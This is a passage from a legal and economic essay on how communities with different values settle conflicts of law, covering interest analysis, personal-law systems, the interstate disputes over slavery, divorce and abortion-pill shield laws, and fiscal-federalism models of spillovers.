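In a true conflict, both states have a reason to want their own law applied. The standard example is *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1976. Harrah's, a casino in Nevada, advertised for customers in California. Fern and Philip Myers drove there from California, and the staff kept serving them after they were obviously drunk. On the way home, Fern Myers drifted across the centre line in California and hit Richard Bernhard's motorcycle. California made tavern keepers liable for injuries caused by customers they had served while drunk. Nevada did not, because its courts feared that tavern owners would face ruinous claims. California's law was meant to protect people on its roads, such as Bernhard, while Nevada's was meant to protect its tavern owners, such as Harrah's.

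Currie would have had a California court apply California law, and his method implies that a Nevada court would have applied Nevada's. He accepted that result because he thought judges should not weigh one state's policy against another's, which he called "a political function of a very high order". A legislature could gather the facts and answer to voters for its choice. His position is consistent, but it favors whoever chooses the court. Currie later softened it, suggesting that a court facing an apparent true conflict should first see whether it could read its own state's policy more narrowly.

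The legal scholar William Baxter had proposed another solution, comparative impairment, in 1963. The court asks which state's policy would suffer more if the other state's law applied, without asking which policy is better. Sullivan reasoned that California could hardly protect its roads if casinos just across the border could attract Californians, get them drunk and send them home. Nevada would lose less because serving drunk customers was already a crime there. The ruling also exposed only taverns that sought Californian business, and they could insure against the risk. Bernhard could therefore sue under California law.

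The same reasoning can favour an outsider. Sullivan cited a 1957 case in which California wanted to seize a car used to carry marijuana, although a Texas lender still had a claim on it. California protected lenders only if they had investigated the buyer's character, which Texas did not require. The court upheld the lender's claim because taking only the wrongdoer's share would do little harm to California's drug policy.

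Judges probably cannot measure impairment without deciding how much a policy matters. In *Bernhard*, they misjudged their own state's priorities. Sullivan called California's interest "important and abiding", but in 1978 the legislature rejected the decision by name and abolished most of the liability it rested on. Judges will find the priorities of an unfamiliar religious community even harder to assess.

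### From open standards back to rules

Under the Second Restatement (1971), a court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the issue. In Roosevelt's description, the judge in a tort case lists where the conduct and the injury occurred, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them was centred. The judge then considers these connections in light of seven factors, including the states' policies and the parties' expectations. Even the Restatement's chief drafter, Willis Reese, saw this method as a temporary way for courts to reach sensible results that later drafters could turn into narrower rules.

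Roosevelt now leads that work as chief drafter of the Third Restatement. Its drafts distinguish rules that regulate conduct, such as speed limits, from rules that allocate losses, such as a bar on suing one's spouse. Where the events happened matters most for conduct rules, and where the parties live matters most for loss rules. On the islands, a limit on smoke would apply by territory, while a rule that believers may not sue one another would apply to believers wherever they went.

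The project is well advanced but unfinished. The American Law Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) reports that on 18 May members approved a sixth tentative draft, with material on trusts, contracts, agency and business organisations. The institute scheduled another meeting of advisers for 5 November, listed under its *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws*.

Its drafters have argued over how far a legislature can control the reach of its own law. Wisconsin's wrongful death statute, for example, covers deaths "caused in this state". Roosevelt holds that this limit is part of what the law means, so a Michigan court must respect it and cannot apply the statute to a death in Michigan. The law professors Lea Brilmayer and Carlos Vázquez reply that such a limit is itself a choice-of-law rule, which other states are free to ignore. Roosevelt's view would suit value communities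 better, because a community could limit its law to its own territory and know that no foreign court would extend it. On either view, no community can order another's courts to prefer its law.

People can also choose the law themselves. Most international supply contracts name the law that will govern them, and courts usually accept the choice unless it has no reasonable basis or offends a fundamental policy of a state with a much stronger interest. O'Hara and Ribstein (2000) would rely more heavily on such choices. They regard the ability to escape a bad law as a check on legislators, and they would have states protect their regulatory concerns through explicit legislation instead of leaving judges to guess their interests. Choosing the law by contract works well for communities that trade with each other, but it does little for spillovers, because the people affected may have no agreement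 with whoever causes them, as with Bernhard and Harrah's or the farmer and the smoke.

### The public policy exception

Nearly every legal system has a public policy exception, which lets a court refuse to apply the law its own rule selects if that law offends the forum's basic values. Judge Benjamin Cardozo interpreted the exception narrowly in *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918), a New York case about a death in Massachusetts. He wrote that a foreign law must violate some basic principle of justice, morality or tradition, and that merely differing from New York's law is not enough.

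Courts have often used the public policy exception more freely. Currie listed "local public policy" among the devices judges used to escape the results of rigid rules. *Against Comity* (Weinberg 1991) gives a later example from South Dakota, which still followed the place-of-injury rule in 1989. Its supreme court declined on public policy grounds to apply the law of the place of injury, which would have stopped a passenger from suing a spouse. The exception helped the court avoid a poor result in that case, but courts can equally use it to override a rule that was working well.

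Courts will almost never need the public-policy exception if their communities differ only over time limits for lawsuits, but they will use it in the cases where they disagree if one community regards the other's marriages as sinful or its labour contracts as slavery. A narrow exception may force judges to take part in what they consider a serious wrong, while a broad one leaves choice of law working mainly between communities that already agree. American disputes over slavery, divorce and abortion all ran into this difficulty.

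### Deference as a repeated game

A court that defers to another state's law gives up something its own community wants, so it needs a reason. Kramer (1990), in *Rethinking Choice of Law*, and Brilmayer, in a 1991 book, drew a reason from the theory of repeated games. They argue that each state does better if all of them sometimes defer, even though each is tempted to apply its own law in any single case. Weinberg, who opposes the argument, notes that Kramer concedes a state would generally lose more than it gained if it alone deferred.

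Two islands, for example, might have 100 true conflicts a year, with each island's courts hearing half. In every case, one island gains 3 points if its law applies, while the other gains 1 point if its own law applies instead. Each island has the bigger stake in half the cases heard in its own courts and half of those heard in the other's.

- If both always apply their own law, each wins 25 big stakes and 25 small ones, for 100 points a year.
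- If both defer to the island with the bigger stake, each wins 50 big stakes, for 150 points.
- If one defers and the other never does, the one that defers gets 75 and the other 175.

Cheating gains an island 25 points in the first year. If the other island then stops deferring for good, the cheating island loses 50 points in every later year. Deferring is therefore worthwhile as long as each island values each year's results at least a third as much as the previous year's. In this model, that threshold is always the smaller stake divided by the bigger one.

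In this model, differing values are such a problem because moral spillovers can raise the smaller stake. If strong feelings about a practice raise it from 1 to 2.7, deference adds only 7.5 points a year and the threshold rises to 90%. If both sides care equally about every case, deference adds nothing. An argument about passengers' claims against drivers probably can't raise a stake this way.

Each island must also be able to tell when the other has cheated. *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System*, an essay from the Jean Monnet Center at New York University, argues that clear rules help because anyone can tell when a court breaks them, while a vague standard lets a court hide its bias. AI might narrow that difference, since a system that could easily read every judgment could check whether a court kept finding that its own state had the "most significant relationship" to the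 case.

Even clear rules can be unfair. In the essay's example, Germany's main contacts with Spain are German tourists going south and Spanish workers moving north. A rule that applies the law of residence to both consumer contracts and divorces would sound neutral but always select German law. The essay therefore argues that a common authority should write the rules, and quotes Baxter's remark that baseball would not survive if the players umpired. American states and members of the European Union have such an authority, and they also share many values, which makes it easier for them to defer to each other's laws.

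Weinberg objects that the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is weak, because a court deciding a dispute chooses for both states at once, and the other state's courts may never face the same question. She also argues that American courts tried neutral rules for decades and abandoned them because they produced irrational results. This historical point has less force against Kramer and Brilmayer than against Beale, because much of the irrationality came from false conflicts, and Kramer and Brilmayer propose deference only in true ones. Weinberg is harder to answer when she objects that rules requiring a court to sacrifice its own state's policy invite evasion, which the public policy exception makes easy.

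### How courts behave

If states were locked into mutual selfishness, their courts should favour forum law. Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, found no such bias in a database of American vehicle-accident cases or in an experiment. He did find some bias towards plaintiffs in both state and federal courts, and some towards local residents in state courts only. Whytock (2009), in *Myth of Mess*, likewise argues that the usual picture of biased and unpredictable judges is wrong for international cases in American courts. According to *Experimental Evidence Related to Diversity Jurisdiction's Assumptions* (2026), experiments by Klerman and Jonathan Nash did not find consistently solid evidence of bias against people from other states.

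China appears to be different. Tsang's *An Empirical Study on Choice of Law in China* notes the long-standing belief that Chinese courts show a "homeward trend", a tendency to apply domestic law whenever they can. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Homeward Trend in Chinese Choice-of-Law Cases*, Tsang examined 15,755 contract cases from 2007 to 2018, and Chinese law governed nearly all of them. This is weaker evidence of a homeward trend than it seems, because many contracts that end up in Chinese courts have their closest links to China anyway.

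Clear rules may also restrain judges less than the theory assumes. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, gave American federal judges either the old place-of-the-wrong rule or the modern standard. The rule may have constrained judges more than the standard did, but even when the rule seemed clear, their decisions were less predictable than the researchers expected. Judges given the standard tended to follow the place of the wrong instead.

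These findings count against the idea that courts always favour their own law, but they give the repeated-game account only weak support. None of them shows that judges defer because they fear retaliation, and habit or professional training would produce the same pattern. Car accidents are also among the least moralised disputes courts hear, so in the model's terms the smaller stake was already small. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how judges would treat a community whose way of life they found repugnant.

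### Personal law

All these methods assume that each community has its own courts and territory. Under personal law, neighbors can follow different codes on matters such as marriage and inheritance, usually according to their religion. The Ottoman Empire let Christian and Jewish communities, known as millets, run their own courts for family matters, but members could often take a case to an Islamic court instead. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that this pressured Christian and Jewish courts to bring some of their rules closer to Islamic law so that members would keep using those courts.

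The communities were not equal, and when members of one household fell under different codes, the ruler's code usually applied. A Muslim man could marry a Christian or Jewish woman, but a Muslim woman could not marry a Christian or Jewish man. If a Christian wife converted to Islam, the marriage ended unless her husband converted too. Conversion out of Islam was punishable by death until the 1840s.

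Israel inherited a version of this system through British rule. Rabbinical courts control marriage and divorce for Jews, while Muslims, Druze and the recognised Christian churches have their own courts. Israel has no general civil marriage, and a rabbinical court will not marry a Jew to a non-Jew. Many mixed couples who can afford the trip therefore marry abroad under another country's law, often in Cyprus, and a 1963 Supreme Court decision requires the state to register them as married. Civil courts handle most divorces between people of different faiths.

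India has separate family laws for Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis. The Hindu code also covers Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains. Couples of different religions can marry under the Special Marriage Act of 1954, a civil law open to everyone. It requires 30 days' public notice, which gives hostile relatives time to interfere.

Conversion created a different problem. Hindu law allows a man one wife and Muslim law in India allows up to four, so some Hindu husbands converted to Islam to marry again without a divorce. In *Sarla Mudgal v. Union of India* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the first marriage remained under Hindu law, so the second was void and the husband could be prosecuted for bigamy. This rule fixes the governing code at the wedding, so one spouse cannot change it alone. It protects the other spouse well, but a sincere convert remains partly bound by the law of a religion he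 has left.

The state of Uttarakhand has moved away from separate religious codes with a uniform civil code, which took effect on 27 January 2025 and applies the same rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance to residents of every religion. It bans polygamy and gives sons and daughters equal inheritance rights. Supporters point to the gains for women, many of whom had fewer rights under religious codes. Critics see an attack on Muslim practice and object that the code exempts officially recognised tribes. The code also requires unmarried couples who live together to register or face possible jail terms, which few religious codes in India had attempted. Choice-of-law problems remain because the code also applies to Uttarakhand's residents when they live elsewhere in India. A Muslim couple from Uttarakhand living in Delhi may be subject to a different marriage law from their Muslim neighbours.

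### Communities without territory

A value community whose members are scattered across many cities, or meet mostly online, has no territory in which to apply its law. Personal law is the closest fit for its internal affairs, provided that people join openly and the code governing a marriage stays fixed unless both spouses agree to change it. A civil code must be available to mixed couples and to people who belong to no community. The parties to a contract can choose which law governs it, and AI could make this much easier by explaining an unfamiliar code before they sign.

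Harm to outsiders needs a different rule, because an injured stranger has not accepted the community's code or contracts. For physical damage, the law of the place where it happens is still the best starting point. But if the same rule applied to an online message that reaches a thousand places, the sender could have to obey a thousand codes, or in practice the strictest. *Bernhard* offers a reasonable limit. A community should be subject to the law of a place if it deliberately seeks out people there, as Harrah's sought out Californians, but not if they merely find its public website.

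These rules don't fit children well. A baby born to parents from two communities hasn't joined either one or signed any agreement, and if the parents separate, each may sincerely believe that the other's code would ruin the child's life. The law of the place where the child lives can at least settle the dispute under rules that neither parent wrote, but this requires a territorial court whose authority both communities accept.

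## When states stop honouring each other's law: slavery, divorce and abortion

Unlike the islands, the American states have a court above them all and a written duty to respect each other's judgments. Even so, comity between them has broken down when one state's law offended another's morals. The conflict over slavery ended in war. The states quarrelled over divorce for decades and then lost interest. The conflict over abortion began in 2022, and its outcome is still unknown.

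### Slavery

*An Imperfect Union* (1981), by the historian Paul Finkelman, traces what courts did when slaveholders took enslaved people into states that had abolished slavery. In the early decades, free and slave states both conceded a good deal. Pennsylvania let visitors keep their slaves for up to six months, and New York for up to nine. Courts in Kentucky, Louisiana and Missouri often accepted that a person whose owner had settled in a free state became free and stayed free after returning to the South.

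Massachusetts took a harder line in *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836). Mary Slater had come from New Orleans to visit her father in Boston, bringing Med, an enslaved girl of about six. Local opponents of slavery went to court, and Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled that Med was free. He reasoned that comity covers things that every nation treats as property, but slavery conflicts with natural right and exists only where local law creates it. In effect, he applied the public policy exception to slavery as a whole. His ruling did not protect people who had escaped, because the Constitution required free states to return them, and he left open the case of an owner who was only passing through.

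The duty to return fugitive slaves caused worse trouble. In 1837 Edward Prigg and three other men seized Margaret Morgan in Pennsylvania and took her and her children to Maryland without the certificate that Pennsylvania law required. Pennsylvania convicted Prigg of kidnapping, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Justice Joseph Story held that an owner could recapture a slave anywhere in the Union and that no state could interfere. But he wrote that returning fugitives was a federal task, so states did not have to let their own officials be used for it.

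Free states acted on that second point. Massachusetts in 1843 and Pennsylvania in 1847 passed personal liberty laws that forbade their officials to help slave catchers and closed their jails to them. Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which put federal commissioners in charge of enforcement. Alleged fugitives could not testify, and officers could order bystanders to join the hunt. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone into slavery and $5 for letting the person go. Several northern states then passed stronger liberty laws. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Act unconstitutional and freed Sherman Booth, an editor who had helped a fugitive escape. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1859, but the Wisconsin court never filed the order.

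Southern courts stopped deferring too. In 1852 Missouri's supreme court abandoned its precedents and ruled that Dred Scott was still a slave, although he had lived for years on free soil. In 1859 Mississippi's highest court refused to recognise the freedom of a woman whose father, also her owner, had freed her in Ohio.

*Lemmon v. New York* settled the question that Shaw had left open. In 1852 Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon were moving from Virginia to Texas with eight enslaved people and had to change ships in New York. A judge there freed all eight, and the state's highest court upheld the ruling in 1860 by five votes to three. Many northerners feared that the US Supreme Court would use an appeal to force slavery on the free states, but the Civil War began before it could. When South Carolina declared its reasons for seceding in December 1860, it complained about the personal liberty laws and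 about New York's refusal to let slaveholders even pass through with enslaved people.

### Divorce

In the 1930s South Carolina allowed no divorce and New York allowed it only for adultery, while Nevada would divorce anyone who had lived there for six weeks. In 1940 O. B. Williams, a North Carolina shopkeeper, and Lillie Hendrix, the wife of his clerk, spent six weeks in Las Vegas. They divorced their spouses, married each other and went home to North Carolina, which convicted them of bigamous cohabitation.

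The Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *Williams v. North Carolina* (1942). It held that if either spouse has a genuine home in a state, that state can end the marriage and other states must accept the divorce. Justice William Douglas acknowledged that this might offend North Carolina's policy, but he accepted that as a consequence of a federal system. North Carolina could still dispute whether the home was genuine. It retried the couple and persuaded a jury that they had never really made Nevada their home, and in 1945 the Court let the new convictions stand.

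Two decisions in 1948 did more to calm the dispute. Under *Sherrer v. Sherrer*, if both spouses had taken part in the divorce case, neither could later dispute where they had lived. Couples who agreed to divorce could therefore rely on an out-of-state decree. In *Estin v. Estin*, the Court held that a Nevada divorce ended a marriage but did not cancel the support a New York court had already ordered the husband to pay. This meant a state could recognise the divorce and still protect the spouse left behind.

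The disagreement over divorce eventually ended. California introduced no-fault divorce in 1970, most states soon followed, and New York was the last to do so, in 2010. The Court's rulings probably helped, because a strict law at home achieves little once anyone who can afford to travel to another state can avoid it. Attitudes to marriage were also changing everywhere.

### How telehealth shield laws work

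In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and left the matter to the states. Thirteen now ban abortion at every stage of pregnancy. But federal rules let doctors prescribe abortion pills after an online consultation and let pharmacies send them by post. A woman in Louisiana can therefore consult a doctor in New York and take the pills at home.

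A shield law bars a state's officials from helping another state punish conduct that their own state permits. *States as Shields* (Wiley, 2025) counts 22 states, plus the District of Columbia, with shield laws that protect abortion providers against civil liability. Eight of the laws explicitly apply wherever the patient is. KRGV's *Inside the legal fight over the telehealth clinics* lists the eight as California, Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington.

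The protection comes from many small provisions. Louisiana, Arkansas, and Alabama's *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*, which opens their case against three of these states, describes the usual ones:

- The governor may not extradite the provider, and officials may not help investigators from other states.
- Courts may not recognise the other state's judgments.
- Medical boards may not discipline the provider, and insurers may not withdraw cover.
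- Packages need not identify the prescriber fully, or in some cases at all.
- In some states, the provider can sue whoever brought the original lawsuit.

*Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, counted 91,000 telehealth abortions in 2025 for patients in states with total bans. Louisiana accounted for 9,350 of these, or about 780 a month. The three states suing cite a Society of Family Planning count of about 1,000 a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas. The two counts differ by about a fifth for Louisiana, but both show a substantial supply of pills despite a total ban. Telehealth providers also get around milder restrictions. North Carolina permits abortion until nearly 13 weeks but forbids sending the pills by post, and *Interjurisdictional Abortion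 Wars* (Ramesh) reports that out-of-state telehealth providers still accounted for about 18% of abortions there in the first half of 2025.

### The Texas judgment against Dr Carpenter

In December 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for prescribing abortion pills to a patient in Texas. She did not respond, and in February 2025 a Texas court ordered her to stop and to pay $100,000 in penalties, according to UCLA Law's *Shield Law Challenges* (2026); Ramesh gives the sum as $113,219.59. The next month, Texas tried to file the judgment in New York so that it could collect, but the county clerk refused, citing New York's shield law. A New York court upheld the refusal on 31 October 2025, and Texas appealed in May 2026.

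Texas relies on the Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires each state to honour the "public Acts, Records, and judicial Proceedings" of every other. The Supreme Court applies this duty loosely to statutes and strictly to judgments. A state can refuse to apply another state's law on public policy grounds, and New York does not have to apply Texas's abortion law to what a doctor does in New York. But once a court with jurisdiction has given a final judgment, other states must normally enforce it, even if the law behind it violates their public policy. Wiley gives the example of *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), in which two men had gambled in Mississippi, where the transaction was illegal. The winner obtained a judgment in Missouri, and Mississippi's courts had to enforce it.

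New York's best defence is a separate exception for penal judgments, under which no state has to carry out another's punishments. The leading case is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A creditor of a failed New York company had won a judgment there against a former officer, whom state law made personally liable for the company's debts because he had signed a false statement about its capital. The creditor tried to collect from the officer's shares in a Maryland company, but Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they considered the New York law penal. The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to compensate a private person for a wrong. Since the creditor had sued for himself and could recover only what the company owed him, the law was compensatory and Maryland had to enforce the judgment.

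Ramesh argues that the judgment against Carpenter is penal. Only the attorney general can collect the penalty, its minimum is $100,000 for each violation, and the same conduct is a felony. But a state's claim isn't penal merely because the state brings it, and in 1935 the Court required states to enforce each other's tax judgments. Still, a tax pays for public services, while a fixed sum for breaking a criminal prohibition looks like a fine, so Ramesh is probably right. The limits of the penal exception are less certain because, as Wiley notes, courts have seldom applied it to civil judgments.

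Private lawsuits are a greater threat to the shield. Texas's House Bill 7 lets private citizens sue people who send abortion pills into the state. Jerry Rodriguez, a Texas man, is suing Remy Coeytaux under it, a California doctor who he says supplied pills to his former partner, and he has added a claim for wrongful death. The law's bounties look like punishment, even when a private citizen collects them, because they bear no relation to the plaintiff's loss. But damages for wrongful death are compensation, so if Rodriguez won them, California would have little basis in *Huntington* for refusing to enforce the judgment.

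Feldman (2026), in *All My Patients Live in Texas*, accepts that New York is vulnerable here and recommends that the state instead concede that such judgments are valid but limit how creditors can collect them, as a pending New York bill proposes. States control how creditors collect debts within their borders, but a court might still conclude that a state that lets nobody collect a judgment has refused to honour it.

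Even an uncollected judgment affects providers. Wiley points out that they must avoid travelling to, or keeping money in, the state that ruled against them and any other state that would enforce the ruling.

### Extradition

Louisiana has used criminal law. In January 2025 a grand jury indicted Carpenter for prescribing pills to a Louisiana teenager, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite her. A year later another Louisiana grand jury indicted Coeytaux, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, refused as well.

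Free states once refused similar requests. In *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861), the Supreme Court held that Ohio's governor had a duty to surrender a man accused of helping a slave escape from Kentucky, but that no federal authority could force him to do it. The Court overruled the second part in 1987, so a federal judge can now order a governor to comply. That probably does not help Louisiana, because the constitutional duty covers only people who "flee from justice", and nothing suggests that Carpenter was ever in Louisiana. Ramesh explains that the accused must have been physically present in the state at the time of the crime, and that the Court has rejected the idea that someone acting from elsewhere could count as present.

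Many states' laws let a governor surrender someone who committed a crime from a distance. New York's shield law removes that choice in abortion cases, but California's refusal rested on an executive order. During the 2026 campaign for governor, the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, promised to honour extradition requests in such cases. By July, California legislators were considering a bill that would require governors to refuse them, according to *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor* (Fortiér, 2026).

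### The suit before the Supreme Court

On 30 September 2026 Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the Supreme Court to directly hear a case against New York, Massachusetts and California. The Constitution allows this in disputes between states, though the Court seldom agrees. Mary Ziegler, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026), said that no state had sued another over shield laws before.

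The three states argue that *Dobbs* let each state decide for itself and that New York is now deciding for Louisiana. They call the laws "swords disguised as shields" and want the Court to declare them unconstitutional and stop officials from enforcing them. Besides full faith and credit, they rely on the equal sovereignty of the states and on the limits on state interference with trade, which the pork producers invoked unsuccessfully in 2023. They also claim that the pills are a public nuisance, as states claimed about each other's sewage in the early twentieth century.

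ACLJ (2026), a conservative legal group, develops the full faith and credit argument further. The Supreme Court has held that a state may not adopt a policy of hostility to another state's laws. ACLJ argues that New York has adopted such a policy, because its officials may investigate conduct under New York law but may not help outside investigators looking into the same conduct. This is a better argument than the complaint's broad appeal to *Dobbs*, because it identifies a rule that treats other states' laws worse than New York's.

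California, Massachusetts and New York reply in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed on 30 November, that other courts can decide these questions. They add that the challengers cannot attack dozens of separate provisions as a single unit and have not shown that the provisions cause the alleged harm. The last point has some force, because one of the best-known suppliers, Aid Access, is a Dutch organisation, and striking down American shield laws would not put its founder within Louisiana's reach. It would, however, expose the American doctors who now prescribe openly.

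Each side accuses the other of reaching across a border, and each is partly right, because the doctor prescribes the pills in one state and the patient takes them in another. Beale's old rule would have placed the wrong in Louisiana, where the last event happens. Interest analysis would find a true conflict, since one state has an interest in protecting fetuses within its borders and the other has an interest in protecting its doctors.

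In the week of the reply, 18 Republican attorneys general and 52 Republican members of Congress filed briefs urging the Court to take the case. Henderson reported that, as of 3 December, the Court had not said whether it would. Providers were still mailing pills. The three challengers have also sued 30 providers in a federal court in Louisiana, accusing them of false advertising and other misconduct, and that case could go ahead whatever the justices decide.

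Texas has meanwhile moved the other way. On 20 November Paxton, who leaves office in January, dropped his suits against Coeytaux and the founder of Aid Access, and against Debra Lynch, a Delaware nurse practitioner. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, had promised not to bring such cases and called challenges to shield laws "judicially absurd". The election brought these defendants relief that no court had given them, but private citizens can still sue under House Bill 7, as Rodriguez has, and a later attorney general could bring new suits.

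### Why divorce settled and slavery did not

In the slavery cases, opponents of slavery saw the enslaved person as the victim, while slaveholders saw an owner robbed of property. Abortion also divides states over who the victim is. Officials in Louisiana see a child killed, and sometimes a woman whose partner slipped her the pills, while officials in New York see a patient denied care and a doctor facing prison for providing it. In the repeated-game model, deference is worthwhile only when one state has more at stake than the other, and here each believes it has everything at stake. In the divorce cases, a deserted wife in North Carolina was a victim too, but much of her loss was money, which a court could order her husband to pay.

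Compliance also required more action in some cases than in others. After *Williams*, North Carolina had only to leave a remarried couple alone. The Fugitive Slave Act required northerners to help send a neighbour back to slavery. Texas's demand falls between the two, since it wants New York's clerks and courts to help collect a fine from a New York doctor. People will often tolerate a neighbour's practice that they would refuse to help enforce. Story's opinion in *Prigg* let states refuse that help, and the peace might have lasted longer if Congress had kept to that arrangement, although the people whom slave catchers seized would have suffered for it.

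Where an act takes place explains less about these conflicts than one might expect. Couples went to Nevada to divorce and then returned home, so Nevada's divorces affected other states too. In the abortion conflict, though, location seems to matter a great deal. UCLA Law's list from July 2026 contains six legal actions over abortion, and all six concern pills prescribed from another state rather than women who travelled to a clinic. The seventh action on the list was a Texas demand for a Seattle hospital's records on gender-affirming care for Texans. It ended in 2024 when Texas withdrew the demand and the hospital agreed not to do business in Texas, which is roughly how the islands would handle it.

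North Carolina obeyed the Supreme Court over divorce and Wisconsin defied it over slavery, perhaps because states obey when they can bear to lose. The contrast therefore doesn't show that obedience to a court keeps the peace. The divorce rulings also gave North Carolina something, including a second chance to convict. *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) left opponents of slavery with almost nothing, because the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. In the abortion conflict, the Court has not yet given an order that either side could defy.

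Three cases from one country are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since the conflict over abortion is unfinished. Slavery involved the strongest claims of victimhood and the most burdensome duties, but the southern economy also depended on it, and no dispute over divorce or abortion pills involves money on that scale. The conflict over divorce may have ended simply because North Carolinians came to want what Nevada offered. In a fourth case, states disagreed for about two decades over recognising same-sex marriages, until the Supreme Court established a nationwide right in 2015. That conflict ended because a single national rule replaced the states' different ones, so the states never had to learn to defer to each other.

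Technology could make disputes like the one over abortion pills more common. Doctors can already post pills into a state without entering it, and AI systems that diagnose and advise will make many other services available from a distance too. A community can search parcels at its border, though this reduces its members' privacy. If its members could make a drug at home from downloaded instructions, searching parcels would not stop them, and there might be no doctor to sue.

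## Federalism: matching authority to how far effects travel

New York and Louisiana cannot settle their dispute over abortion pills partly because they disagree about who the victim is. Islands that argue over smoke may at least agree that it ruins crops, but they still have to settle who decides how much smoke is too much. In a federation, local governments make some of these decisions and a central government makes the rest. Economists have proposed dividing them on the principle that the government that decides should cover the people its decision affects.

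The economist Mancur Olson called this "fiscal equivalence" in a 1969 article about collective goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone in an area whether or not they pay. If a government covers less than the area that benefits, it will provide too little, because its taxpayers bear the whole cost while outsiders get part of the benefit. If it covers more, some people pay for things that never reach them. Olson wanted a separate government for every collective good with its own boundary. On the islands, that might mean a council for each town's street lamps, a board for each river and one authority for the whole archipelago's air. Residents would have to pay for and monitor all these bodies, so real federations use only a few levels of government, even though their borders fit most problems badly.

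Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem, set out in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), covers goods whose benefits stay inside each community and which cost the same whoever provides them. For such goods, letting each community choose its own level is at least as good as imposing a single level on all of them, because a community that likes the uniform level can still choose it. Local choice is better if communities' tastes differ. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) describes the economic purpose of decentralisation as adapting what governments provide "to local tastes and circumstances". The theorem no longer holds once benefits cross borders, because each community may then ignore the benefits to its neighbours when it chooses.

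### How much spillover justifies a central rule

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, analyse this trade-off in a model that works well for two islands. Each community buys clean air at a cost of 1 per unit. If community i buys g_i units and its neighbour j buys g_j, community i receives a benefit of

m_i[(1 − k) ln g_i + k ln g_j]

Here m_i is how much the community values clean air, and k is the share of the benefit that spills over. When k is 0, each community benefits only from its own clean air. When k is 0.5, a unit of clean air helps both communities equally, wherever someone buys it. The logarithm again models diminishing returns.

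A community that decides for itself ignores how its spending benefits its neighbour. It buys until one more unit would bring it a benefit of only 1, which happens at g_i = m_i(1 − k). A central government that must set a single level for both communities counts the benefits to both, and its best choice is the average of the two m's.

Suppose the m's are 4 and 2. Without spillover, local choice gives the communities 4 units and 2, which is what each wants, while a uniform rule gives both 3. As k rises, each community buys less under local choice because more of the benefit goes to the other community. The two communities' total benefits minus costs are higher under local choice until k reaches about 0.17, after which they are higher under the uniform rule.

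If the m's are 5 and 1, the average is still 3, but the uniform rule now misses what each community wants by 2 units instead of 1. Local choice therefore remains better up to a higher k, about 0.20. The threshold rises only slightly because wider disagreement also makes local choice worse, since the community that cares most about clean air depends for part of it on a neighbour that provides hardly any. At 5.9 and 0.1, this second effect outweighs the first, and the threshold falls back to about 0.15. Differing values are thus a good argument for local choice when effects stay mostly within each community, but a much weaker one when a community that cares a great deal lives beside one that barely cares.

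Oates assumed that a central government would treat every community alike. Besley and Coate drop that assumption and find that no arrangement could then do better than a benevolent centre. It would buy m_i(1 − k) + m_j k for each community, which counts the benefit on both sides of the border. The case for local choice must therefore rest on how central politics works.

In one version of their model, each community's representative has an even chance of controlling the central budget, and taxpayers in both communities share the bill equally, so the community in control pays only half the price of what it buys. It buys 2m(1 − k) units for itself and 2mk units for its neighbour, the latter only because some of the benefit spills back. The table compares the possibilities when m is 4 in one community and 2 in the other, and a quarter of the benefit spills over. Only the differences between values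 in the last column matter, because its zero point is arbitrary.

| Who decides | Units where m = 4 | Units where m = 2 | Net benefit to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each community for itself | 3 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Centre with a uniform rule | 3 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Benevolent centre, free to vary | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| Centre controlled by the first community | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Centre controlled by the second community | 1 | 3 | −1.25 |

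With an even chance of either community taking control, local choice stays better until k is about 0.35, twice the threshold for a uniform rule. Requiring uniformity also limits the damage a community can do when it controls the centre. If it had to buy the same amount for both communities, it would choose either 4 or 2 units each, and the average net benefit would be 0.24 instead of −0.62. Small value communities may therefore have good reason to insist on uniform central rules, even though such rules fit nobody exactly.

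The working paper *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) adds that more spillover does not always strengthen the case for central decision-making. If communities deciding for themselves spend more than a central government would, each gains more from its neighbour's spending as the spillover grows.

Fiscal equivalence handles moral spillovers poorly. News of how one community lives can reach all the others, so if offence counted as an effect, nearly all decisions would be assigned to the central government. A federation of communities with different values therefore has to agree first on which effects count. Even then, it may choose to leave some spillovers alone, as Gerken and Holtzblatt recommend.

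### Evidence that harm collects at borders

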